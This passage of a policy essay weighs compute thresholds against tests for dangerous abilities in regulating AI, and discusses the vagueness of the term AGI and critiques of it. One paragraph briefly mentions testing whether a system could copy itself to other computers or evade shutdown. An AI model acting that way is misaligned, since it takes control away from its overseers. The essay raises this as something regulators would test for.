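A threshold of computing power works like the weight limit above which drivers need a special licence. Weight is easy to measure and has some connection with the harm a crash would cause, although a heavy lorry is not always more dangerous than a light one. Before training starts, developers can also estimate how much computing power they will need, so a regulator can use the threshold to decide which projects to examine in advance.

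A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just below the EU's threshold. With 120 billion parameters the total is about 1.1 × 10^25, just above it. Nobody would expect the second model to be suddenly more dangerous, but every numerical limit has this problem, including speed limits.

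The more serious objection is that computing power can become a worse guide to ability over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^24 three years later. A company could then build an equally capable system without coming near the threshold. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds attractive to decision-makers but crude, because the same amount of computing can produce different abilities, companies can adjust their training to stay below a limit, and outsiders often cannot check the figures. Ability also depends on more than training, as Astra's different scores on the ARC-AGI games show.

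Regulators could instead test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. These abilities are closer to what regulators want to prevent. Sarma and colleagues note that they may appear before AGI, however it is defined. A narrow system that could only design viruses might be extremely dangerous, yet it would fail every test of general intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use such abilities in their safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger protection.

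Tests of ability have weaknesses too. Testers can run the full tests only once a model is at least partly trained, and they may miss an ability that appears when someone gives the model better tools. The second part of the Sanders–Casar definition is especially hard to test, because nobody can safely check whether a system could disempower humanity. Regulators could test for some of the skills such a system would need, such as copying itself to other computers or evading shutdown, but they would have to decide which combination was enough.

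The two methods work better together. Regulators can use computing power to choose which models to examine, then decide how to respond based on what those models can do. The EU uses computing power in roughly this way, since it requires models that pass the threshold to be evaluated but does not ban them. For policies on employment and education, Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking economic effects instead, because these usually leave more time to respond than a dangerous ability does.

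Neither method needs the word AGI, but a broad term is still useful because a very general system might be dangerous in ways that nobody thought to include in a list of dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to ask a Pentagon committee to think about AGI, but a much weaker reason to imprison someone for building it, because people need to know in advance what they could be imprisoned for.

### Whether vagueness serves the people who use the term

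In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AGI is a vague term, mostly defined to suit the finances of those trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. In their view, the promise of AGI helps technology leaders attract private and public money while avoiding responsibility for present problems. They say this promise helped motivate Stargate, an enormous investment in AI infrastructure that President Trump announced in January 2025, and a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states.

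The history of the Microsoft agreement supports part of this argument. The 2019 definition suited OpenAI, the reported profit test suited Microsoft, and neither company had a scientific reason for its preference. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition was unchanged, but the public had no way to check it.

But the same history shows that a precise definition can serve private interests just as well as a vague one. Hanna and Bender themselves describe the $100 billion test as much better defined than the others, but it was also the one most obviously designed around investors' money. Vagueness also stopped being useful to the companies once a great deal depended on the definition. If it had still suited both of them, they would have had little reason to replace the clause with dates and a cap on payments.

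Hanna and Bender also argue that a program good at one thing, such as predicting words, should not be presented as able to do important social and scientific work. This argument has held up poorly. Developers begin by training these models to predict words, but by 2026 the resulting systems could translate a large program into another programming language and help prove theorems. The warning is more convincing for problems such as homelessness, where a lack of intelligence may not be the main obstacle.

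Lawmakers, as well as AI companies and their admirers, use the idea of AGI. Sanders and Casar rely on a similarly loose concept to restrict those companies, and Congress used AGI to make the Pentagon consider risks, safeguards and human control. Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could lead officials to plan for things they might otherwise neglect. Hanna and Bender could answer that the same officials might instead spend their time on the harm existing systems already cause. That is a fair objection to the committee's priorities, but it would apply equally if Congress had defined AGI perfectly.
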